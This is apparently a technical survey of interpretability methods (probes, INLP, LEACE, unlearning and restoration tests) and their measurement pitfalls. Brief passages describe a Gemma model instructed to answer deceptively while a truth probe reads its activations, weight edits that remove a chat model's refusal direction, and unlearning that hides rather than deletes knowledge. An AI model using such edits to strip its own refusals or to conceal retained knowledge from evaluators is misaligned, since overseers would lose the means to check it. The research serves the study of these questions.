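*Refit the Probe* illustrates this with a label y that a network writes into two coordinates, so that h = (y, y). The probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves h′ = (0, y), which defeats the original probe, but a refitted probe reads y perfectly from the second coordinate. The effect on the task depends on what the later layers read:

| Later layers read | Task accuracy | Original probe | Refitted probe |
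|---|---|---|---|
| The first copy | Collapses | Chance | 100% |
| The second copy | Unchanged | Chance | 100% |
| Neither copy | Unchanged | Chance | 100% |

The last two rows are identical, so unchanged task accuracy cannot distinguish a model that relies on y from one that ignores it. If accuracy collapses, the later layers depended on the deleted coordinate, but in a real network that coordinate may also carry other information. The test never shows how the model would perform without y, because y is still present.

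Deleting a probe's direction can remove one copy of a feature and leave another nearly intact, because real copies differ in how noisy they are. With two exact copies, a probe might well weight both equally, and deleting its direction would then remove both. Suppose instead that y is +1 or −1, and each copy is y plus independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. The best linear probe weights each copy by one over its noise variance, which gives weights of 100 and 4. Its direction is 2.3° from the first coordinate, so deleting it barely changes the second copy, and a refitted probe still predicts y with 97% accuracy. Deleting the direction between the two class means, (1, 1)/√2, would have removed y completely. The best direction for reading a feature is therefore not always the best one to delete.

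### Refitting after one deletion

The experiments in *Refit the Probe* used three tasks in which a model has to keep track of something as it reads a sequence:

- *Parity:* whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- *S₃:* the combined effect of a series of permutations of three objects, with six possible values.
- *Dyck:* the current nesting depth in a string with two kinds of brackets, from 0 to 10.

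The probe's label was the same as the task's answer. The study trained five architectures: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a running state along the input) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Each had four layers and activations with 128 entries. Four training runs of every combination gave 60 models. The study also fine-tuned larger pretrained models, including Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M. It used a further task, counting brackets in Python code, only for probing.

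After the probe's direction was deleted, a refitted probe still had an accuracy of 1.000 on Dyck at the transformer's first layer. On Parity at Mamba's last layer, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after refitting. In 58 of the 60 small models, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of its starting accuracy. Both exceptions were Mamba models trained on Parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy. For labels with more than two values, a probe uses several directions, and refitted probes recovered their accuracy even after all those directions were deleted.

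After the deletion, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy on Dyck, while losses on Parity and S₃ were between 0% and 4.9%. An appendix lists losses of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models, so the small figures may depend on the exact set-up. Refitted probes could still read both labels after the deletion, so these losses don't show that the models need nesting depth or that they can do without parity, though a researcher without those probes might have concluded both.

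The same caution applies to single units. Linear probes rank the units that respond most selectively to particular classes as the most important, but *Much Easier Said Than Done* found that deleting these units did little damage to image classifiers.

Some features lie along a single direction. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) looked for the property of a word's sound that determines whether it takes "a" or "an". After one direction was deleted from the word embeddings of three models, neither a second linear classifier nor a small neural network did better than about chance. Redundancy is worth testing for each feature, and the test requires fitting only one more probe.

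### Deleting directions until no probe works

If one deletion is not enough, a researcher can keep going. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe for the feature.
2. Project the probe's direction out of the activations.
3. Fit a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

If the collected directions are orthogonal unit vectors w₁, …, w_k, the edited activation is

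h′ = h − Σ (h·wᵢ)wᵢ.

The researcher then makes this edit inside the running model and measures task accuracy. In the two-copy example, INLP deletes the first coordinate, then the second, and stops.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a test of which properties a model uses. They removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it could still predict words. For each property, they kept deleting directions until the probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class. Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what those directions encode, so they also measured the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. If the random deletion does as much damage, the result is not evidence that the model uses the property.

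Removing coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, required removing 264 directions and cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not reduce accuracy, although a probe could read that information with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage caused by removal.

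*Refit the Probe* applied the same test to its models, with a limit of 100 directions for small models and 256 for pretrained ones. It reports relative loss, the share-lost formula applied to task accuracy with chance as zero.

The table shows averages over four training runs. Chance is 0.50 for Parity and 0.09 for Dyck.

| Task and model | Directions deleted | Refitted probe | Relative loss | Loss, random subspace |
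|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dyck, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

On Parity, deleting the subspace caused 0.71 and 0.89 of the maximum possible loss in the two pretrained models, while deleting random subspaces of equal size caused less than 0.03. Deleting a single direction had caused a loss of at most 3.6%, so those near-zero losses were misleading.

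The random control needs careful interpretation on Dyck, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, only 22% of the signal along any fixed direction. That is probably enough for a two-way answer, which depends only on a sign, but not for telling eleven depths apart. Deleting 32 directions gives a cleaner comparison. The transformer's relative loss was then 0.83, against 0.04 when the deleted directions were random.

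*Refit the Probe* concludes that the models depend on the representations its probes can read, but the evidence for this is weaker than the losses suggest. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained models reached chance before the limit. The small LSTM lost nearly all its accuracy on Parity while a refitted probe still scored 0.859, which matches the first row of the two-copy table, where the model collapses but the feature is still readable. Also, parity is the model's own answer, and in most of these models it becomes readable only at or near the last layer, so removing it just before the output layer is almost bound to ruin the output.

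### When the probe fails but the task survives

In one training run of the small Mamba on Parity, a refitted probe scored at chance (0.514) after INLP removed 23 directions from the last of four layers, but the model's accuracy did not drop. Presumably only normalisation and the output layer come after that layer. If these still produce the right answer, the activations must still contain parity in a form that the linear probe did not detect.

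Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, found the same problem in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On their test sentences, the answer depends on only two known properties. INLP reduced the accuracy of probes for both properties to about the level of always guessing the most common class, but task accuracy hardly changed. When they then removed the answer itself, the accuracy of the probe for the answer fell from 78% to 41% in one version of RoBERTa, while the model's own accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%.

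They suggest that the activations are highly redundant and that INLP deleted too little. They also describe the classifier on top of these activations as linear, which would make it a linear probe for the answer, and it was still right about 78% of the time after INLP. So either the classifier is not really linear or the fitted probes had stopped finding a signal that was still there. Comparing a refitted probe with the model's own output layer takes almost no extra work, and here it would have shown that the removal had failed.

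Random controls were uninformative here because deleting a few random directions out of many never affected the task. Rozanova and colleagues propose the opposite edit: keeping only the directions that INLP finds and deleting the rest. Task accuracy then rose quickly as they added directions for the answer, and more erratically when they added random ones.

### Linear erasure in closed form

INLP often deletes far more than it needs to. A probe's weights depend on the noise as well as on the difference between the classes, so each round can leave part of that difference behind. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, computes the whole edit at once:

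r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

Here W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the labels. The formula subtracts the part of each activation that varies with the label.

After LEACE is applied, all classes have the same mean, which is exactly the condition for linear guardedness. *LEACE* proves that no other edit of the form Ax + b achieves this with a smaller mean squared change to the activations. For K classes, it deletes at most K − 1 directions. With 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE deleted 17 directions, whereas INLP deleted 360 and a probe could still beat always guessing the most common tag. The number of rounds INLP needs is therefore a poor measure of how many copies of the information a network holds. INLP deleted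 an average of at least 66 directions to remove parity, a two-way label, although deleting one direction is enough to equalise the class means.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which deletes the directions between class means without whitening. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each deletion, then after deleting the same number of random directions. The unedited model scored 94.1%.

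| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (random 4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones for two of the three properties. For grammatical relations, INLP made 779 projections, some of them overlapping, in a space with only 768 dimensions, which leaves little of the representation intact. LEACE and mean projection needed only 41, and with them targeted deletions always did more damage than random ones. Elazar and colleagues had found that removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's performance by 87 percentage points. With LEACE the drop was about 7 points, so most of the original drop probably came from removing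 other information.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers and only the data used to compute the edit. As He and colleagues point out, the means and covariances are estimates, so the classes may still differ slightly on new examples.

An ablation fitted on one set of examples can leave the information recoverable in another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tried to delete the language of a question from the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used competition mathematics problems in eleven languages to find ten directions, which are enough to capture every difference between the languages' mean activations. Deleting these directions should therefore stop any linear probe from identifying the language of those problems. When they tested the deletion on a second set of simpler problems, the original probe's accuracy fell to between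 24% and 36% in three of the models, but refitted probes stayed above 99.7%. The languages apparently also differed along directions that the first set had not revealed.

A random subspace is a weak control when the targeted directions carry much more variance than average. Deleting ten random directions left the original probe at 100% accuracy, but this does not by itself show that the targeted deletion hit language specifically. In the same three models, deleting the directions with the most variance, which Punglia and colleagues found without using language labels, also lowered the original probe's accuracy substantially.

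### Faults in the measurement

Even a well-chosen deletion can give a meaningless result if the researcher probes one tensor and edits another. In common software, a Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, so the stored stream lacks that output and is one block behind. *Refit the Probe* found that the stored stream differed from the true one by 31% in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. For Pythia, the last stored activation has already passed through the final normalisation, whereas an edit to the block's output takes effect before it. An earlier analysis that probed and edited different tensors had suggested that Mamba-130M had no layer where deleting a direction mattered on Dyck. When both used the same tensor, deletion at layer 19 removed 46% of the performance the model could lose.

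Activations can also have almost no variance along a probe's direction. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, then divide the probe's weights by the same numbers to get a direction in the original activations. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and the probe gives each a weight of 1, the converted weights are 0.1 and 10. The direction then lies almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies, so deleting it changes very little. On Parity, the probe direction in Mamba-130M had about as much variance as a random direction. Deleting it reduced the model's performance by 0.02%, which is no evidence about parity. The paper disregards deletions of a single direction unless that direction has at least three times the variance of a random one.

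Ties between layers also make the choice of a "best" layer arbitrary. On Dyck, every small architecture had two to four consecutive layers with a probe accuracy of exactly 1.000. For Mamba, the software picked layer 2 in two training runs and layer 3 in the other two. Deletion reduced performance by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3, so the difference between layers looked like variation between training runs. A fixed rule avoids this, such as taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the highest accuracy.

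Reporting every layer is better still, because probe accuracy and the damage from deletion often peak at different layers. In Mamba-130M on Dyck, the probe did best at layer 23, where deletion caused a loss of only 0.7%, compared with 46% at layer 19.

### Later layers that restore the feature

Even if an edit completely erases a feature at one layer, later layers may restore it. Attention blocks can copy the feature from other positions, and any later block can recompute it from whatever information the edit left. The model may then perform normally because it restored the feature, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model never needed it.

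Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing coarse part-of-speech tags at one layer of BERT and fitting new probes at all later ones. The later probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal when the tags were removed at one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below when they were removed in the second half of the network. The pattern reversed when the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context. With the word hidden and the tags removed at the second layer, later probes never scored above about 42%. One explanation is that later layers can work out a word's part of speech again when the word is visible.

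Steering, which adds a vector to the activations instead of deleting one, can fade in a similar way. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate how happy or sad a story was, and tried to shift the ratings by adding a probe's weight vector at a single layer. Probes detected the change at that layer, but it disappeared within a few layers and the ratings stayed the same. Adding vectors over a span of seven layers did change the ratings.

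Bigelow and colleagues think that later layers corrected the edit. That may be right, but each layer had its own probe with its own weights, so the added vector could also have stayed in the residual stream, along a direction that the later probes and the model itself hardly read. When they instead added the difference between two class means, editing one layer was enough, which suggests that the choice of direction was at least part of the problem.

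One remedy is to edit every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted one direction at all 80 layers of a model to prevent later layers from writing it back. Off-track responses fell from 21 in 50 to 9 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while deleting a random direction made almost no difference.

*LEACE* does the same for a whole feature with a method called concept scrubbing. Because an edit at one layer changes the input to the next, the method computes the edits in order, each from activations that already reflect the earlier edits. Removing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. *LEACE* presents this as strong evidence that language models rely on parts of speech. For two of the larger Pythia models, however, the error rose above 3 bits,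 which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.66). A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should do better than that, so the edits probably also disrupted other things.

### Removing the target and sparing the rest

An ideal edit would remove the target completely and leave everything else alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures how well edits to BERT meet both criteria, using subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door". The target was the number of the subject (singular or plural), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb.

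Their measurements use separate probes, trained on unedited activations. For a deletion, *completeness* depends on how close such a probe's answer comes to an even split between the k possible values:

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · TV(p, uniform),

where p is the probe's predicted distribution and TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. *Selectivity* measures how little the edit changes the predictions for the other property, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing at all scores badly despite its perfect selectivity.

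At BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes the target | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes the target | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverses the target, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses the target, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

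Making an edit stronger generally increased completeness at first but eventually reduced selectivity. No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in the last three.

The low completeness of INLP and RLACE does not necessarily mean that the subject's number survived. Suppose that after a deletion the probe assigns 99% probability to "singular" for every sentence. Its output then carries no information about the subject, but TV is 0.49 and completeness is only 0.02. Canby and colleagues recognise the underlying problem that their probes were never trained on activations without a grammatical number. AlterRep's perfect score does not show that the original value is gone either, since a probe refitted on the reversed activations might recover it. For a claim of erasure, it would make more sense to measure completeness with a refitted probe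 and use the original probes to check that the other properties have not changed.

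## Testing whether the model can still use what the probe reads

A probe score can stay steady after an intervention even when the model has lost the feature. A steady score can also be correct, since the feature may still be in the activations and the intervention may have changed only what later layers do with it. A probe does not show whether the model uses the feature, so evidence of use has to come from those later layers.

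### A feature silenced at the output

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to trace completely. It compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs them:

h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b).

The encoder E has a column for each feature, the decoder U has a row for each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Because 16 features must fit into four dimensions, some share directions, and the researchers gave features A and B exactly opposite directions. They kept the encoder fixed while training the decoder and bias, first to reconstruct the inputs and then with an extra penalty on B's output.

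Across 30 networks, the AUROC of B's output for detecting B fell from 0.853 to 0.504. A linear probe on the hidden activations still scored 0.867, as it had to, because the encoder had not changed. These scores don't show how the output lost a signal that was still present in the activations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that B's score before the ReLU is x_B − x_A + b. With b = 0, an input with only B at strength 0.6 scores 0.6, and one with only A at the same strength scores −0.6, which the ReLU sets to zero. If training lowers b to −1, the scores become −0.4 and −1.6. The ReLU now sets both to zero, although the input with B still scores higher before it. Restoring the old bias brings the difference back. When Samanta and colleagues restored the bias, B's AUROC rose to 0.820, and restoring B's decoder weights as well returned it to exactly 0.853.

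The example also shows how a recovery can be false. If we replace the ReLU with an absolute value, the outputs become 0.4 for B and 1.6 for A, so the silent output is active again but responds more to the wrong feature. After this change, inputs with only A ranked above inputs with only B in all 100 networks of a larger set. A researcher who tested only inputs containing B would have seen its output rise and counted that as recovery, so such tests also need inputs without the feature.

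Silencing B's output changed only B's decoder row and bias, so it left A's output unchanged. Erasing B with LEACE also brought B's AUROC to chance, but it more than doubled the reconstruction error for A, which lies on the same axis.

However, training did not choose this route when the encoder was free to change. B's encoder column then shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, the linear probe fell to 0.511, and restoring the bias no longer helped. The penalty on B was not even necessary. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank the column almost as much, because B is independent of the other features and so acts as noise in their reconstruction. If v is B's encoder column, σ² the variance of B and n the number of outputs, the noise adds

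(σ²/n) vᵀHv

to the error, where H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each hidden direction. Gradient descent shrinks v along every direction to which they respond. (The formula treats the decoder's response as fixed, so it only approximates real training.) Even then, a more flexible probe made of decision trees detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931, but a little added noise reduced it to chance.

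### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so a feature that survives at first may later be lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a feature lasts, using an artificial grammar with a known correct analysis for every sequence.

Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with an ordered pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, or synonyms, at each level, one per rule. No two symbols at the same level share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the whole tree from the tokens.

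Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level, and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the kept rules. The training included no explicit penalty for using deleted rules and no new rules to learn. They tracked three things:

- *Generation.* The model generates sequences, and the researchers count how often their trees contain a deleted rule.
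- *Representation similarity.* The researchers take a sequence x built from kept rules and swap one expansion for a deleted synonym to get x′. They then compare the standardised last-layer activations ĥ, which have d entries: q = (1/d) E[ĥ(x)·ĥ(x′)]. A value near 1 means that the swap makes almost no difference. For comparison, they also measure q after replacing the symbol with a different one.
- *Prediction in context.* The rules leading down to the last token are all kept ones, but the rest of the sequence uses deleted rules. To predict the last token well, the model has to work out which symbols the deleted expansions stand for.

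At the start, about half of the rules in generated sequences were among those to be deleted. This share fell to nearly zero early in fine-tuning, first at the level closest to the tokens and last at the root. Meanwhile, the similarity stayed close to 1 and prediction in context close to the best possible. Both began to decline at about the same time, after orders of magnitude more training steps.

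The prediction test is the most direct evidence of suppression, because it involves no probe. It showed that the model's later layers still used the meaning of rules the model no longer generated. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by giving the model the first half of a sequence, written with both kept and deleted rules. In the large majority of cases, the model added a second half that fitted the first and used kept rules.

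### Why the representation lasts longer

The learning rate η affects the two kinds of forgetting differently. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, changes each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies at random, most of the movement cancels and the weight moves only about η√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second, so tripling the learning rate makes the first process three times as fast and the second nine times as fast.

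Luo and colleagues fine-tuned with three learning rates (η) spanning a factor of ten. The curves for generation coincided when plotted against the number of steps times η, and those for representation similarity coincided when plotted against the number of steps times η². Fine-tuning apparently pushed the outputs steadily away from the deleted rules, while the representation degraded through accumulated noise.

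Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representation decayed along the same curve, so continued pressure against the deleted rules was not the cause. In the other, they pulled the weights towards their pretrained values. A strong enough pull preserved the representation for the whole run, but the model stopped generating deleted rules just as quickly. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could make the representation disappear sooner.

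A stable probe score after fine-tuning therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested. Training the model for longer, or with a higher learning rate, may remove the feature.

### A probe that never trains on the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also fitted a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict a node's symbol from activations. They trained it only on sequences built from kept rules, so it could not learn the deleted rules from its training data, and tested it on sequences in which that node used a deleted rule. Accuracy stayed near 100% (chance is about 4%) long after the behaviour had gone, and its eventual fall followed the same η² scaling as the similarity measure.

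An ordinary refitted probe would have trained on labelled examples of the deleted rules, so it could have learned from them which expansions go with which symbol. Hess and colleagues' probes learned in much the same way to separate classes that the network had never trained on. The grammar probe has no such examples, so it can succeed only if the model still represents a deleted expansion much as it represents the kept synonyms.

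Researchers could use the same design for any intervention that targets some members of a category and not others. In the novelist example, they could fit a probe for "French" on the novelists that an edit did not target, then test the probe on those that the edit did target.

A fall in this probe's accuracy is harder to interpret. The model might now represent the deleted expansions in a separate region, where they still identify the symbol but a probe fitted on kept rules cannot recognise them. In the grammar experiment, prediction in context got worse at about the same time, so the model was at least using the information less well.

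### The same pattern in English and French

To test natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped generating French. Two measures of its internal knowledge of French changed only after about step 100. One compared the activations for French sentences with those for the same words in shuffled order, which become more alike as the model stops encoding what a sentence means. The other measured how well the model could use a French passage to predict the start of the next English sentence. The researchers found the same order of events when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they used English and Turkish.

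The gap is much shorter here than in the grammar. At 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, 100 steps are about 3.3 million tokens, or a thousandth of the pretraining text. A language model may therefore pass quickly through the stage in which a feature is silent but intact. The evidence from larger models is also weak. Fine-tuning two Qwen2.5-Coder models on particular formatting styles produced a similar separation only in limited cases.

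### Putting the old values back

The prediction test works because the grammar has a second task that requires the deleted rules. Most unlearned features have no such task, so researchers often use restoration instead, putting the feature's old values into the changed model and checking whether the behaviour returns. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) calls this a stronger test than probing because the model's original classifier may be unable to use a feature that a probe can read.

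Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied it to 12 image-unlearning methods. They used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ten classes, one of which they then removed. They found features for that class with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They selected 20 or 40 of its features, depending on the dataset, that were active mainly for the removed class. Deleting these features from the original model cut its accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and barely affected its accuracy on the other classes.

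For each test image, they ran the original and unlearned models and changed each selected value in the unlearned one to

ĥ = h_unlearned + α(h_original − h_unlearned).

The rest of the unlearned model then processed the result. The table gives accuracy on the removed class before restoration and at the best of three layers afterwards, for half of the methods:

| Method | Birds (CIFAR-10) | Gas pumps (ImageNette) |
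|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% → 99.6% | 0% → 99.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0% → 100% | 0% → 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% → 100% | 0% → 95.9% |
| UNSIR | 0% → 86.7% | 0% → 82.3% |
| SSD | 1.3% → 48.3% | 0% → 38.6% |
| EU-K | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class without deleting it, but that EU-K, which resets layers, does delete it.

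The first row makes both conclusions doubtful. The "retrained" model in that row is the pretrained model fine-tuned again without the class, and it recovers as fully as the unlearned models. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. Their explanation is plausible because Gao and colleagues found that pretraining also removed the gap in probe accuracy. But if the reference model scores 99.6%, a score of 100% doesn't show that an unlearning method failed.

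The size of the change is also a problem. Setting α = 1 would restore the original values, but Jang and colleagues used α = 10. If a feature's value was 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the formula gives 15.5, nearly eight times the original. A change that large might produce the answer "bird" even if ordinary bird activations could not.

A failed restoration also doesn't prove deletion. If a method resets later layers, they may no longer use the restored values as they did before, even if earlier layers still encode birds. Restoring the old values can also disrupt the model. With another method, Bad-T, restoration reduced accuracy on birds from 9.5% to 0.6% or less.

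### When the restored values contain the answer

A deeper objection is that the restored values may supply the missing information themselves. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *TULIP*, with an experiment designed for another purpose. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on facts about fictional authors and another on the same data without some of those authors. On text about the missing authors, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many are easy to guess. When they replaced its activation at the current token with the first model's, accuracy rose to 100%.

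The second model had never seen these facts, so it could not have been suppressing them. The transplanted activation already encoded the next token, and the remaining layers only had to decode it. Counting this recovery as evidence of hidden knowledge would therefore produce a false positive. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) states the general principle that an evaluation should add as little information as possible to the model it tests.

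One answer is to reverse the direction of the transplant. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, take activations from the unlearned model and put them into the original, which can still decode the facts. They do this one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts the answer, and measure how far the answer's average log-probability drops. They also make the same transplant from a model trained without the facts. The share erased at a layer is then

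Δ_unlearned / Δ_retrained,

limited to values between 0 and 1. Suppose the retrained model's activations lower the log-probability by 2.0 and the unlearned model's by 0.5. The unlearning method has then erased a quarter of what the original model encoded there. The overall score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model's activations cause a larger drop.

This is the share-lost formula with the original model's later layers in place of a probe. The reference also helps identify cases where those layers supply the fact themselves, because the retrained model's activations would then cause little drop either. The method excludes layers where that drop is below 0.05. When Lee and colleagues tested models that had never seen half of the target facts, the scores were between 0.46 and 0.50. The measure also had the highest AUROC of the 20 they compared, 0.971,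 for distinguishing 30 models trained on the facts from 30 trained without them.

Its main weakness, which an original probe shares, is that the score would indicate erasure if unlearning rotated the activations far enough, even if the information remained. Lee and colleagues describe cases in which the measure still detected knowledge after shifts that made other internal measures inaccurate, but a high score should be checked with a refitted probe.

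### Controls for a successful restoration

Even a restoration that adds nothing from another model can be misread. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) disabled attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, in three language models, then restored the heads' own activations from the same prompt. In one model, restoring a head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage to performance on questions about adding and subtracting times. This could be mistaken for evidence that the head carries the requested operation.

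To test this, Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head had carried general context from one prompt to the other. None of the other heads Quirke tested this way passed either, though the full set of controls covered only about half of the model-task combinations.

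Restoration tests on unlearned models need similar controls. In the bird experiment, a researcher could insert the bird values while the model processes a picture of a ship. If the model then answers "bird", the inserted values are enough to produce that answer, and the recovery on bird pictures is not evidence that anything about birds survived. Changing randomly chosen SAE features by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

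### Features that move the probe and features that move the output

A probe can also correctly detect that information about a concept survives, even though the part the model used is gone. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When they instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", the probe still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

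They used an SAE to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 SAE features and ranked these in two ways: by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features on one list were also on the other. They then deleted sets of features and counted how often the answer changed:

- Features high on both lists changed 13% of answers when they deleted 16 features, and 27% when they deleted 54.
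- Features high only on the probe's list changed 6%.
- Random features changed 1%.

The probe's score showed the opposite pattern. Deleting the probe-only features shifted it by 24%, while deleting the shared ones shifted it by only 5%. Removing only the shared features could therefore change many of the model's answers while barely changing the probe's score.

The separation is less clear than these figures suggest. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%, so the direction does affect behaviour. Sixteen features chosen by a third method, which also accounted for how strongly each one was active, changed 17.6% of answers and shifted the probe's score by 40%. The mismatch therefore comes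 largely from judging features by the probe's weights alone.

In a sample of 800 statements, the deletions also changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" but only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The deletions made the model favour "False" rather than making it honest.

### Behaviour that returns although the edit remains

An internal check can also show that an edit is still in place after its effect on behaviour has gone. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to strengthen a direction for brief answers. In separate copies, they removed or weakened a refusal direction. They then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data, in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal.

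In SOLAR-10.7B, the brevity edit shortened the average answer from 127 tokens to 72, and fine-tuning returned it to 128. Across all five models, the refusal edit lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning raised it to 61%. Fine-tuning removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, but it reversed no more than 0.79% of the weight edit in any run.

The refusal edit's remaining effect varied with the kind of further training. The edit kept 98% of its effect after reinforcement learning with a reward model, but this training also used different data, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the training method caused the difference.

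Glass and colleagues think that the models found other ways to produce the old behaviour, though they did not trace any. A model might use another copy of the signal, like those that survived deletion in *Refit the Probe*, or later layers might respond more strongly to what the edit left behind. Either way, the edited weights would look almost unchanged, and a probe that reads only the edited direction could easily miss the recovery. The researcher therefore has to measure the behaviour again after any further training.

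## What a fall in probe accuracy leaves open

When a refitted probe's accuracy falls to chance, the model may have lost the feature, or it may still encode the feature in a form that no linear probe can detect. The model may also keep the feature in weights that no longer write it to the activations.

### Two signs and their product

Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, and separate coin tosses set each to +1 or −1. The label is the product of a and b, so it is +1 when their signs match and −1 when they differ.

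Logistic regression scores 50% and a classifier that multiplies the two entries scores 100%, as with the French novelists, whose nationality was encoded the same way. A linear probe's AUROC is also exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. The probe ranks activations by w₁a + w₂b. When the signs of a and b match, this score is either w₁ + w₂ or its negative, and when they differ, it is either w₁ − w₂ or its negative. Each class's scores are therefore symmetric around zero, so neither class tends to rank higher.

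Later layers can do this multiplication. For two signs,

ab = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|),

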